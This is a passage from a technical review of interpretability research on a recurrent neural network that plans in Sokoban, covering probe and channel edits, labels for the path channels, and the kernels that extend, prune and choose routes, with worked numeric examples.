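- The *agent-directions* probe makes the equivalent prediction about the agent's own movement, and reached 72.3%.
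- The *next-box* probe marks the square of the box that the agent will move next, and reached 74.2%.
- The *next-target* probe marks the target that will receive the next box, and reached 54.3%.

The two direction labels come from the Cambridge group. The other two mark one square on the whole board, so together they give the next item in the agent's schedule. (The group also looked for stored values of competing plans, without finding any.)

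The probes read both the hidden state and the cell state, which together have 64 numbers per square in each layer. Some of them read all three layers at once. The Cambridge probes read only the cell state. The training data came from the agent's play on hard levels. The experimenters left out the first five steps of each episode because they expected the activations to be noisy while the network was still settling on a strategy.

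Probe training also included a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero. With a stronger penalty, a probe uses fewer numbers from the state and is usually less accurate. The box-directions probe still scored 73.1% with only 63 non-zero weights, and the next-box probe scored 69.7% with 51, so much of the information is in a small part of the state.

These F1 scores are not comparable with the Cambridge ones. The FAR.AI group added up the correct and incorrect answers for all classes before computing a single score, which gives common classes more weight than macro F1 does.

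The box-directions probe also correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps. The 90% figure covers only pushes the agent made, so it doesn't count predicted pushes that never happened. Still, most late pushes are present in the network's state long before the agent makes them, which we wouldn't expect if the network chose each move by reflex.

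### The smallest edit that reaches a chosen score

To change a move, the experimenters raised the probe's score for a different direction to a chosen level $\alpha$, while altering the activations as little as possible. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the probe reads at a square, $p$ the probe's weights for the wanted direction, and $\delta$ the change to be made. The new score has to satisfy

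$$(h + \delta) \cdot p \ge \alpha$$

If $h \cdot p$ is already at least $\alpha$, no change is needed. Otherwise, any change can be split into a part along $p$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\delta = t\,p + u, \qquad u \cdot p = 0$$

The score then rises by $t\lVert p \rVert^2$, whatever $u$ is. But the squared size of the change is $t^2\lVert p \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2$, so a non-zero $u$ makes the edit larger without raising the score. The smallest edit has $u = 0$ and just enough of $p$ to close the gap, which means $t = (\alpha - h \cdot p)/\lVert p \rVert^2$. Both cases fit in one formula:

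$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

Take $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 30$. The starting score is 3, so the gap is 27. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 25$, the edit adds $27/25 = 1.08$ times $p$, giving

$$h' = (1, 0) + 1.08 \times (3, 4) = (4.24,\ 4.32)$$

The new score is $3 \times 4.24 + 4 \times 4.32 = 30$, as intended, and the state has moved a distance of 5.4. Changing only the first number would also give 30, but that number would have to go from 1 to 10, a distance of 9.

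Adding $p$, as the Cambridge group did at its standard strength, gives $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28. This is near the target of 30 only because adding $p$ supplies 25 points, which happens to be close to the gap of 27. Adding $p$ would raise a starting score of −35 only to −10, and it would raise a score of 35 to 60, well past the target. The minimum-change edit would bring the first square to exactly 30 and leave the second unchanged. This difference matters when the experimenters repeat an edit at every step, because repeated additions can build up, whereas the minimum-change edit stops at a fixed score.

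Raising one score may not be enough if another direction also scores highly, so the experimenters set the scores of the rival directions to zero as well. Suppose the example has one rival with weights $q = (4, -3)$. It scores 4 at the start, one more than the wanted direction, and still scores 4 after the edit, because $q$ is at right angles to $p$. Removing the part of the state that lies along $q$ gives

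$$(4.24,\ 4.32) - \frac{4}{25}(4, -3) = (3.6,\ 4.8)$$

Now the wanted direction scores 30 and the rival scores 0. Real probe weights are rarely exactly perpendicular, so lowering a rival's score usually shifts the wanted score a little too.

### How often the edits worked

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied each edit at every step, in the layer the probe was trained on, and checked whether the agent did what the edited label specified. They tried several values of $\alpha$ for each probe and reported the best.

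They reported two success rates. The *average* effect is the share of all attempted changes that succeeded. For the *best-case* effect, they took each occasion on which a box was about to move in one direction, tried the other three directions in turn, and counted a success if any of them worked.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
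| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 43.7% and 77.8% for box directions, with the same figures as here for the other probes.

The best-case rate is meant to exclude requests that the agent had good reason not to follow. On a given occasion, a wall may block one of the three alternatives, and another may make the level unsolvable. If the third works, the occasion counts as a success and the two failures are not counted. The 82.5% therefore means that the experimenters could usually get the agent to make some other push. The 49.3% is the better guide to whether they could choose which one.

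The two rates together give an estimate of how many directions worked per occasion. If both cover the same occasions and the same three alternatives, an average of 49.3% means that about 1.5 directions worked per occasion. On the 82.5% of occasions when at least one direction worked, the average would be about 1.8 out of three. The same calculation for the agent-directions probe gives barely more than one.

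Making three attempts also raises the chance that at least one succeeds by accident. If an edit only made the agent pick one of its four moves at random, each requested move would come up 25% of the time, and at least one of three attempts would succeed about 58% of the time. The box edits did clearly better than this on both measures. The agent edits did much worse, which suggests that they mostly left the original move in place rather than making the agent move at random.

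The next-box probe is the clearest example of a probe that predicts well but gives little control. It was slightly more accurate than the agent-directions probe, but its edits worked only 5.5% of the time. The network may compute which box comes next from the rest of its plan, so that editing the result afterwards leaves the plan unchanged. Or the probe may read only one of several copies of this information. The experimenters could often change where a box went but rarely which box the agent moved next. Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues also doesn't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes.

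### Why edits to the agent's path mostly failed

The low score for agent directions contrasts with the Cambridge results, where edits to the agent's path worked more than 90% of the time in every layer. The Cambridge experiments edited a different network and suppressed an entire short path to the boxes, on levels with only one other route. On the hard set, the experimenters tried to make the agent take particular moves, often when its next step was already fixed by the push it was about to make.

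Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied this on a few simple levels they made. One has a single box next to its target and two equally good paths from the agent to the box. Without intervention, the agent takes three steps along the right-hand path while the decoded arrows grow towards the box. Just after the arrows connect, it turns round, walks back to the start and takes the left-hand path. The detour adds six steps and lowers the reward by 0.6 points, with no benefit.

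When the experimenters used the agent-directions probe to write arrows along either path, on the first step only, the agent followed that path to the box. So the agent's arrows can control its behaviour. The experimenters then built a similar level in which the box, instead of the agent, had two equally good paths. On this level, edits with the agent-directions probe no longer worked, but edits with the box-directions probe made the agent commit to a path.

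The group concludes that the network plans mainly with box directions and relies on agent directions where the box directions don't determine the next move. This agrees with Bush and colleagues' suspicion that their agent first connects boxes to targets and then plans the walking. It would also explain much of the 7.1%, because the hard-set average includes many steps on which the agent is pushing a box. At those steps, an arrow for the agent alone would have to compete with the arrow for the box.

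Part of the failure may come from the probes, which also give weight to numbers that merely vary with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later got higher success rates, especially for the agent's own moves, by editing individual channels directly.

### Pushes that the agent will not make

Some box edits failed because the new push would have deadlocked the level in an obvious way. For example, when the experimenters tried to make the agent push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target, the agent did not do it. They introduced the best-case score because the edits could redirect a box only when the new push would not cause such an obvious deadlock.

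Suppose one empty row separates a box from the top wall, and that row contains no target. The agent plans to push the box right. Changing the box's arrow to UP would direct the agent to push it into the top row, where it would be stuck for good. The network evidently combines the edited arrow with other information about the board, rather than the output layers simply carrying it out as an instruction. That information can outweigh the edit, so the agent makes this push less readily than others.

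The network may follow the consequences of the push and find that the box can no longer reach a target. But a simpler mechanism would also explain the observation. Training on hundreds of thousands of levels could teach the network to weaken any arrow that leads into a square beside a wall with no target nearby, which requires checking only a small patch of the board. The observation can't tell us which explanation is right, especially as it concerns only obvious deadlocks. The agent still fails more than half of the hard levels without edits, so its protection against bad pushes is far from complete.

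Some of the failed box edits were for moves that a competent player would refuse, so the average score of 49.3% understates how much the box arrows influence the network. It is unclear by how much, because the experimenters did not sort the failures into harmful pushes and ordinary ones.

### What happens when the editing stops

Successful edits usually did not last. In one example on an almost empty level, the experimenters used the box-directions probe during the first four steps to impose a roundabout path for the box, and the agent followed it. They made no edit on the fifth step, and the decoded plan switched to a better path with fewer turns. The agent followed that path for the rest of the level.

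The group's explanation is that the plan is spread over the board and an edit changes only some squares, so the others still carry the old plan. If the arrows around an edited square still follow the old route, the convolutions can use them to restore the old arrow as soon as the experimenters stop overwriting that square.

The network might also find the better route again even if no trace of it remained, because every layer receives the board at every tick. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could erase the better route from every square and every layer, write in the inferior one, and then stop intervening. If the agent kept to the inferior route, the leftover arrows must have caused the recovery. If it still switched back, the network must have rebuilt the better route from the board.

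The level with two equal paths for the agent fits either account. Editing only the first step was enough to determine the agent's whole route on that level, but the imposed path was as good as the other one, and the network had not yet completed a plan that could replace it.

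## Finding and overwriting the channels that hold the plan

A probe adds many activations into one score, so a successful probe edit shows that those activations together affect behaviour, but not which of them matter. The FAR.AI group next examined its agent one channel at a time. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, which is few enough for people to inspect every one.

The group's earlier work had suggested that single channels might be enough. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites each square's 32 numbers as a mixture of a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. They found features for targets, for solved and unsolved boxes, and for the agent's next move, but each of these already had its own channel. For the next move,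 the autoencoder features had F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average than the channels. Single channels also did as well as probes that read all the channels. For a move to the left, one top-layer channel scored 85.1% and the probe 85.0%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels in *Interpreting learned search* and labeled 75 of them. They revised the paper in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the new title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

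### Reading a route from two channels

The path channels are of most interest. In the simplest case, a path channel stands for one direction, and a high activation on a square means the network will push a box there in that direction.

The example room is four by four squares with walls on all sides. A box is in row 2, column 2, the agent is directly above it, and the target is in the bottom right corner. Each pair of numbers below gives the activations of a "box down" channel and a "box right" channel, in that order. The values are invented for illustration.

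| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (agent) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0 (box) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 (target) |

The route starts at the box, where the "down" channel is active, as it is on the square below. The "right" channel is active on the next two squares, in row 4, and neither channel is active at the target. The plan is therefore to move the box down twice, then right twice.

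Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this a state-action representation in slides for a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. It pairs a situation (a box on this square) with an action (push it down). The order of the pushes follows from the positions of the squares, so the network doesn't need to store a list of moves or count how many it has made. This fits the Cambridge group's failure to find such a list in its own agent.

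Unlike the channel in the example, some real channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative number. The group also found that 23 of the 30 channels that stand for a single direction of box or agent movement are displaced by at least one square. To measure each displacement, the group tried shifting the board's features by up to two squares each way and kept the shift that best predicted the channel's activations.

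### What the 96 channels contain

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) | A square that a box will leave in that direction |
| Agent movement | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) | A square that the agent will leave in that direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
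| Grid next action | 4 (one per direction) | The agent's own square, if its next move is in that direction |
| Pooled next action | 4 (one per direction) | Every square, if the agent's next move is in that direction |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing clear |

The box, agent and combined channels make up the 59 path channels. A combined channel packs several kinds of move into one number. For example, L1H4 (channel 4 of the middle layer's hidden state, counting layers and channels from zero) is positive where a box will go left and negative where a box will go right. Other combined channels mix box moves with agent moves and are much harder to read by eye.

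Nine of the 20 box channels are in the bottom layer, seven in the middle and four at the top. All eight next-action channels are in the top layer, the only one that feeds the output directly.

People can mislabel channels when they judge them from pictures, so the group tested the labels. For each channel, it fitted a linear model that predicted the activations from five facts about the current board, such as the positions of boxes and empty targets, and 12 facts about the future (box moves, agent moves and the next action, each in four directions). It then fitted a second model using only the five facts about the current board. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations.

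| Group | Current board only | With future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent movement and next action | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| Combined path | 23.4% | 48.0% |
| Entity | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| Unlabelled | 15.5% | 40.2% |

The box, agent and combined channels contain information about the future that can't be derived simply from the current board. The entity channels mostly reflect what is on the board now. But the unlabelled channels also gain a lot from the future moves, and end up not far below the combined ones. Some of them probably hold parts of the plan in a form nobody has recognised yet, so the boundary between path channels and the rest is not sharp.

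### From a planned push to a move

A mark on the board showing that a box will go down moves the agent only after further processing. In the example above, the network has to turn the box's route into a route for the agent, pick out the move due now, and pass it to the output layers.

1. *From box to agent.* To push the box down from row 2, the agent has to move down from row 1. One of the network's filters copies the box-down channel L1H17 into the agent-down channel L1H18, one square higher. The box marks in rows 2 and 3 therefore become agent marks in rows 1 and 2. For pushes to the right, the marks have to move one square to the left instead.
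2. *Filling in the walk.* After two pushes down, the agent is in row 3, column 2, but it has to be in row 4, column 1 to push the box right. The box's route doesn't cover this walk. The agent channels extend routes of their own, which supply the missing moves: left, then down.
3. *Picking out the next move.* The agent-down channel now has three marks, in rows 1 and 2 of column 2 and in row 3 of column 1, and only the one under the agent is due. Some gates of the grid-next-action channels subtract the box-down marks from the agent-down marks. This cancels the mark in row 2, where both are present, and leaves the next push and the later walking move. A further signal marks the square where the agent is and raises all four next-action channels there. The agent channels for each direction then lower the next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, only "down" is strongly active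 on the agent's square.
4. *Spreading it over the board.* The network takes the largest value anywhere in the grid-next-action channel and writes it across the whole of the matching pooled-next-action channel. By the third tick, "down" is high on every square, and the output layers choose that move.

This group records how the agent leaves a square, so the agent's mark and the box's mark for the same push are one square apart, unlike in the Cambridge labels.

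The copying from L1H17 to L1H18 shows how the gates do this. L1H17 marks planned pushes with negative numbers. Its weights to the new content $i$ and the output gate $o$ are positive, so both become negative on the square above, say −0.8. Its weights to the gate $j$ are negative, so the negative numbers open that gate, say to 0.9. Leaving out the older cell state, the new cell value is −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72, and the hidden value is −0.8 × tanh(−0.72), or about 0.49. The agent channel, L1H18, therefore marks the move with a positive number, which is possible only because the FAR.AI agent's output gate can go below zero.

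A channel can also represent different things on different ticks. L2H27, the pooled-next-action channel for "left", signals that move on the last tick of a step. On the first tick, it marks the agent's position, which the network uses in picking the next move.

The group found the forget gate important only in the grid-next-action channels. There, an open forget gate on the agent's square lets the activation build up in the cell state from one tick to the next. Yet the agent performed only slightly worse when the group replaced the forget gate with its average. One likely reason is that they replaced it only on the first tick of each step, while most of the build-up happens on later ticks.

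The agent also kept most of its performance without the old cell state, but none without the hidden state. The group therefore treats the old cell state as a constant $\mu$, which simplifies a layer's output to

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(i \odot j + \mu)$$

In this approximation, a layer carries information over from the past only through earlier hidden states, which feed the gates. The group therefore labelled the channels of $h$ and paid little attention to $c$.

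### When two boxes cross the same square

A map with one arrow per square can't record both moves when one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The network has to store both moves, but the probes avoid this problem because their labels cover only the next crossing.

It does this with two kinds of path channel. Short-term channels hold moves that will happen soon, and long-term channels hold later ones. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, including at least one for each direction, as is one of the ten agent channels. The separation matters because short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. If "right" and "down" were both in short-term channels, the stronger would erase the other. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so they can hold a later move until its turn comes.

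Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the later move passes from a long-term channel to a short-term one. Until the push to the right happens, the short-term "right" channel L0H9 keeps the $j$ gate of the short-term "down" channel L1H17 almost closed. The long-term "down" channel L0H14 acts on L1H17's output gate throughout, but this has little effect while $j$ is almost closed. For example, if $i$ and $o$ are both 0.9, ignoring signs, and L0H9 lowers the input to $j$ to −4, then $j$ is 0.018 and the hidden value is only about 0.015.

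Then the first box moves right. Filters that detect the agent and the box in their new positions add activation of the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the move the agent has just made. L0H9 becomes inactive, and the input to $j$ rises, say to 2. Now $j$ is 0.88 and the hidden value is about 0.6, so "down" appears in the short-term channel.

The group found evidence for this handover by averaging channel activity over many squares where a box left in some other direction and a later push from the same square went down. The long-term "down" channels were active well before the earlier move, and the short-term ones became active only after it. The long-term copy fades in L0H14 as the short-term channels take over, but it stays in L0H24, a long-term channel for "up".

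The two kinds of channel also differ in how far ahead they predict, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a "box down" channel, the AUC is the chance that a square from which a box will go down has a higher activation than a square from which none will. Guessing gives 50%. Short-term channels scored above 95% for moves in the next ten steps but did worse on later moves, which the long-term channels predicted better. Together, the two kinds stayed above 95% up to 50 steps ahead.

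An AUC of 95% still allows some errors. On a board with about 60 squares that no box will leave going down, an average of around three will have a higher activation than a square that a box will leave going down. A few wrong squares can break a route, so although the scores show that the channels contain the plan, they don't show that every route read from them is complete.

### Erasing what the channels remember

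The AUC scores, like probe accuracy, come from watching the agent play. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the path channels to retain its plan by erasing what those channels had stored. They ran the network for a single step on the previous board, starting from a blank state, and copied the resulting values of the chosen channels into the network that was playing. This removed anything the channels had built up over earlier steps and left only what the network can compute from one board in three ticks. The channels still worked normally within the current step.

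| Channels erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9% |

Without the random selection, the path channels might seem more important only because there are more of them. Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing 37 other channels.

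The levels were of medium difficulty, and the group describes the figures as drops compared with the original network, which solves 76.6% of medium levels. If the drops are proportions of that rate, the network still solved about 32% of the levels with the memory in all its path channels erased, and about 69% with the memory in its other channels erased.

So the agent can solve a fair number of levels while recomputing most of its plan at every step. The same group's ResNet, which has no memory, solves 59.4% of medium levels. The 57.6% therefore measures how much the agent relies on its stored plan, not how many levels require one.

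The other 37 channels may still be important despite the smaller drop of 10.5%, because the test removed only their memory. According to the group's notes on individual channels, ablating L1H10, an entity channel that marks boxes and targets, changed the result on 18 of 20 levels. The network can find the boxes again on every new board, so losing their stored positions has little effect, even when the channel itself is essential.

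The 10.5% is also well above zero, so some useful memory lies outside the labelled path channels. The group noticed that unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels, and calls them heuristics. The group is confident that these channels influence the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. This argument is weak because a channel can predict a move almost perfectly without being the only route by which other channels affect it.

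### Overwriting single channels

The most direct test is to write a different move into the channels and see whether the agent makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues did this on 10,000 transitions (single steps of play). They changed the activations according to the channels' labels. To turn a planned push right into a push down, for example, they would lower "box right" and raise "box down". They counted an attempt as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they tried to produce. The group had earlier used this generous standard for its best-case probe scores, which the table includes for comparison.

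| What the experimenters edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9 ± 0.4% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1% |
| Box-directions probe | 82.5 ± 2.5% |
| Agent-directions probe | 20.7 ± 0.7% |

The two highest scores provide little evidence of planning. By the time a move reaches the pooled-next-action channels, the network has already chosen it and the output layers only have to read it, so overwriting it there is close to overwriting the agent's decision. The scores are good evidence that the group has correctly identified the last stages between plan and move, but an agent that never looked more than one step ahead could have such channels too.

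The edits to the next-action channels help locate the network's resistance to obvious deadlocks, which made some of the probe edits fail. The group writes that editing these channels can make the agent take a random action at any step, and these edits almost never failed. Whatever weakens harmful pushes therefore seems to act earlier, while the network is still forming the plan or picking the next move from it.

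The 86.3% result for box channels matters most for the plan itself, because these channels contain pushes that may be many steps away, and changing them usually changes what the agent does. But the test measured whether the agent's action changed at the edited step, so it doesn't show that an experimenter could write in a whole new route that the agent would follow to the end.

The generous standard also doesn't show how precisely the experimenters could choose the new direction. The box-directions probe did much worse when every requested direction counted separately. The box channels might show a similar drop, since some requested pushes would still be useless or harmful.

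### Are the probes only predictive?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that probes are predictive but not causal. A probe can find a pattern that correlates with the plan without finding the activations that produce the behaviour. The scores support this conclusion much better for the agent's movements than for those of the boxes.

For boxes, the channel edits beat the probe by only 3.8 percentage points. The margins of error overlap slightly, since the channel score could plausibly be as low as 84.2% and the probe score as high as 85.0%. If both are 95% margins from independent samples, the difference has a margin of about 3.3 points, so it is still just distinguishable from zero.

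Even that calculation assumes the two tests were otherwise alike. The group edited with probes on Boxoban's hard levels, while the channel paper uses medium levels unless otherwise stated. The agent may accept more of the alternative pushes on a medium level, which could account for a few points by itself. Still, a probe whose edits redirect a box 82.5% of the time is clearly causal in the ordinary sense, and the June 2025 version of the paper describes some of the probes as causal.

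The gap is much larger for the agent's own movement, 53.2% against 20.7%, and a difference in level difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. Here the probe seems to miss much of what controls behaviour. But the 53.2% is hard to interpret because the group included steps on which the agent was pushing a box. The box channels determine the move on those steps, so an edit to the agent channels has little chance of success. If such edits never worked during pushes, a total of 53.2% would mean that they worked on 89% of walking steps if the agent was walking on 60% of all steps, or 67% if it was walking on 80%.

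The 53.2% total could also come from the edits disrupting the network rather than redirecting it, because random moves alone would score about 58% by this standard. Scoring walking steps separately, and comparing the edits with equally large changes to randomly chosen channels, would distinguish these explanations.

Editing with a probe might control the agent less well than editing the channels directly, because the probe puts some of its weight on activations that vary with the plan but that the network doesn't use. Suppose two channels always rise and fall together, but the rest of the network uses only one of them. If the probe gives each channel a weight of 1, an edit along the probe's direction that raises its score by 4 adds 2 to each channel, and the half added to the unused channel has no effect. Someone who knows which channel the network uses can add all 4 to it.

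The displaced channels may make this worse. The direction probes read and edit all the activations at a single position, but most path channels store the number for a square one square away. An edit at that position therefore changes the plan for the intended square in some channels and for a neighbouring square in others. This hardly matters along a straight route, because neighbouring squares usually have the same direction. At a turn, it could leave the network with contradictory directions, and the agent often has to turn as it walks around a box to reach the side it will push from.

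## Disabling the steps that extend, prune and choose routes

The channel edits show that the FAR.AI agent follows the routes in its path channels, but not how the network builds them. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel affects another. They describe how short pieces of route start at boxes and targets, grow towards each other, shrink back from obstacles, and compete where they cross. They tested some of these steps by deleting kernels or reversing the sign of an activation and then examining the plan, but for others they relied on the weights as evidence.

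### Starting from boxes and targets

The encoder's two convolutions have no non-linear operation between them, and a third convolution carries the encoded board to each gate. Three convolutions in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution, apart from small differences at the edge of the board, so the group could combine them:

$$W_{\text{combined}} = W_{qe} * W_{E_2} * W_{E_1}$$

Here $W_{E_1}$ and $W_{E_2}$ are the encoder's convolutions and $W_{qe}$ holds the weights from the encoded board to gate $q$. The combined filter covers nine by nine squares and applies directly to the coloured pixels, so it shows which objects each channel responds to and at what distance.

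In the bottom layer, the filters for the box-movement channels respond to boxes, targets and the agent a few squares away. In a channel for pushes to the right, the filter activates squares to the right of each box, where a route could start, and squares to the left of each target, which a box arriving from the left would have to cross to end its route there. It does this for every box and target, whether or not they will end up connected. One "right" channel, L0H17, is an exception, because its filter starts routes only from boxes and the agent.

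No edit tests this step separately, but the filters fit what Bush and colleagues saw with probes in the Cambridge agent, where routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. A good test would be to delete only the part of each filter that responds to targets, since the backward routes should then disappear while the forward ones remain.

### Lengthening a route and turning a corner

Plan extension kernels lengthen routes. The *linear* ones continue a route in the same direction. A box pushed right from column 3 lands in column 4 and can be pushed right again from there, so the forward kernel copies a "right" mark one square to the right. The backward kernel copies it one square to the left, because a box that will be pushed right from column 8 can get there by being pushed right from column 7.

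Suppose a box is in column 3 of an open row, the target is in column 9, and the encoder has marked only columns 3 and 8. Applying the two kernels once adds columns 4 and 7, and applying them again adds columns 5 and 6, which completes the route.

The *turn* kernels copy marks between channels for different directions. For example, the kernel from "down" to "right" can extend a route forward by putting a "right" mark below a "down" mark, because a push down leaves the box one square lower, where a push to the right could follow. The same kernel can extend a route backward by putting a "right" mark to the left of the "down" mark, because the box may have been pushed right from that square before being pushed down.

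Turn kernels have smaller weights than linear kernels, so on an open square the mark for continuing straight is stronger than the mark for turning. A corner therefore appears mainly where the route can't continue straight. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say that routes extend straight first, then turn near walls or next to squares with a perpendicular direction.

All three layers extend routes, each by about one square per tick, and pass them on to one another. This is one reason why the network has 20 box-movement channels for only four directions. On a 20x20 level, routes had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick. (The paper's text says "steps", but the picture it refers to shows the fourth tick.)

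Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that connect "box down" channels to each other. Many had the expected pattern but most did not, so this account is best read as a description of the kernels' combined effect. Two later experiments support it. In one, the network completed unfinished routes that the group had written into its state. In the other, strengthening the recurrent kernels by a fifth made routes reach further on boards larger than those used in training.

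### Where the lengthening stops

A linear extension kernel applies the same weights everywhere, so by itself it would continue a route past both ends. In the open-row example, the forward kernel would also put a "right" mark on the target in column 9, where the box should stay. The backward kernel would put one in column 2, behind the box, where there is nothing to push.

The group studied what stops a finished route from extending past its ends in L1H13, a "box right" channel of the middle layer. They separated the contributions to the channel's output gate by source. The extension kernels, applied to a finished route, did extend it past both ends, but negative contributions from the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled this extension.

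Walls produce negative values too. When a route growing downward reaches a wall, the wall square becomes negative in the "down" channel. The backward kernel then copies the negative value one square up, to the last open square. This erases the "down" mark that would have pushed the box into the wall, so the weaker "right" or "left" mark from a turn kernel can help start the next straight stretch.

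Separating the contributions shows that they have the right signs in the right places, but not what would happen if they were removed. The wall-square edits described below test that more directly.

### Two routes of equal length

Suppose a larger room contains a three-by-three block of squares. A box is in its top left corner, the target is in its bottom right corner, and the centre square is a wall. The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

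The encoder first marks "down" and "right" on the box's square, "right" on the square to the left of the target, and "down" on the square above the target. The linear kernels then extend each of these four marks by one square. This completes both routes without the turn kernels, because each straight stretch began at the box or the target.

The two routes share only the box's square, where "down" and "right" are both active. The box can leave in only one direction at a time. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other through negative weights, and this determines which way the box goes. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

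A small model shows how quickly such a mechanism can settle a near tie. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square. At each tick, let each one grow in proportion to itself and shrink in proportion to its rival, within limits of 0 and 1:

$$d' = 1.6\,d - 0.6\,r, \qquad r' = 1.6\,r - 0.6\,d$$

Adding the two equations gives $d' + r' = d + r$, so the total stays the same until one activation reaches a limit. Subtracting them gives

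$$d' - r' = 2.2\,(d - r)$$

so the gap more than doubles at every tick. The table starts "down" at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48. The last two columns show the same start with no suppression between the directions, which means replacing 0.6 with 0. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Tick | Down | Right | Down, no suppression | Right, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
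| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The group observed the same pattern in the real network, on a level it built with two equally good routes. Both routes began with similar activations. During steps 1 and 2, the slightly stronger one became dominant and the other faded. "Down" ended up stronger on the box's square, so the plan became down, then right.

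The group then set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero and ran the level again. Neither route suppressed the other, and both stayed active. At least on this level, the network therefore needs these kernels to settle on one route.

The deletion probably removed more than the competition, though, because the turn kernels also connect channels for different directions. This would matter little if the level resembles the example above, where neither route needs a turn kernel, but more on a route with a middle stretch that touches neither the box nor the target. Deleting only the weights that connect the two directions on the same square would be a cleaner test because it would leave turning intact. The experiment also examined the plan in the channels, so we can't tell from it how an agent with two active routes would move.

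### Backing out of a dead end

Competition between directions can also lead the network the wrong way at first, if the winning direction turns out to be blocked. The group studied this on a 20x20 level with one box and one target, which it calls the backtrack level. One route grows forward from the box while another grows backward from the target. The backward route passes three decision points, D1 to D3. It spreads in the opposite direction to the pushes it represents, so a stretch of "down" marks grows upward and one of "right" marks grows to the left.

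1. At D1, the route can continue up, in a "down" channel, or turn left, in a "right" channel. The linear kernel is stronger than the turn kernel, so "down" wins and the route continues up.
2. At D2, there is a wall above. The route turns and continues in the "right" channel L2H9.
3. At D3, the route runs into another wall. The output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative there, which makes the channel negative on the wall square.
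4. The negative value spreads back along the route from D3 towards D2, and the "down" activation at D1 weakens.
5. The "right" mark at D1, which had lost to "down", becomes active. The route grows along this new path until it meets the one coming from the box.

In the slides, where steps and ticks are counted from zero, the route reaches the wall at D3 by step 5, tick 1. L2H9 contains the correct route by step 9, tick 1, which is 12 ticks later.

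The third event follows from how the gates combine. A channel's hidden value is $o \tanh(c)$. Suppose the extension kernels have raised $i$ to 0.8 and $j$ to 0.9 on the wall square. Ignoring the older cell state, $c = ij = 0.72$. With $o = 0.9$, the hidden value would be about 0.56, an ordinary planned move, and with $o = -0.9$ it would be about −0.56. While no route has reached the wall and $c$ is close to zero, the hidden value stays close to zero whatever $o$ is.

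The fourth event needs no separate mechanism, because a kernel that copies positive values also copies negative ones. Suppose A, B and C are the three squares to the right of the wall at D3, all on the failed route. In a simple model of a forward kernel for "right", each square's new activation is its left-hand neighbour's activation plus half its own old activation, limited to between −1 and 1. The wall's activation stays at −1.

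| Tick | Wall at D3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.88 |

The negative values advance one square per tick, erasing the route. If the wall were at +1 instead, the same rule would keep A, B and C positive.

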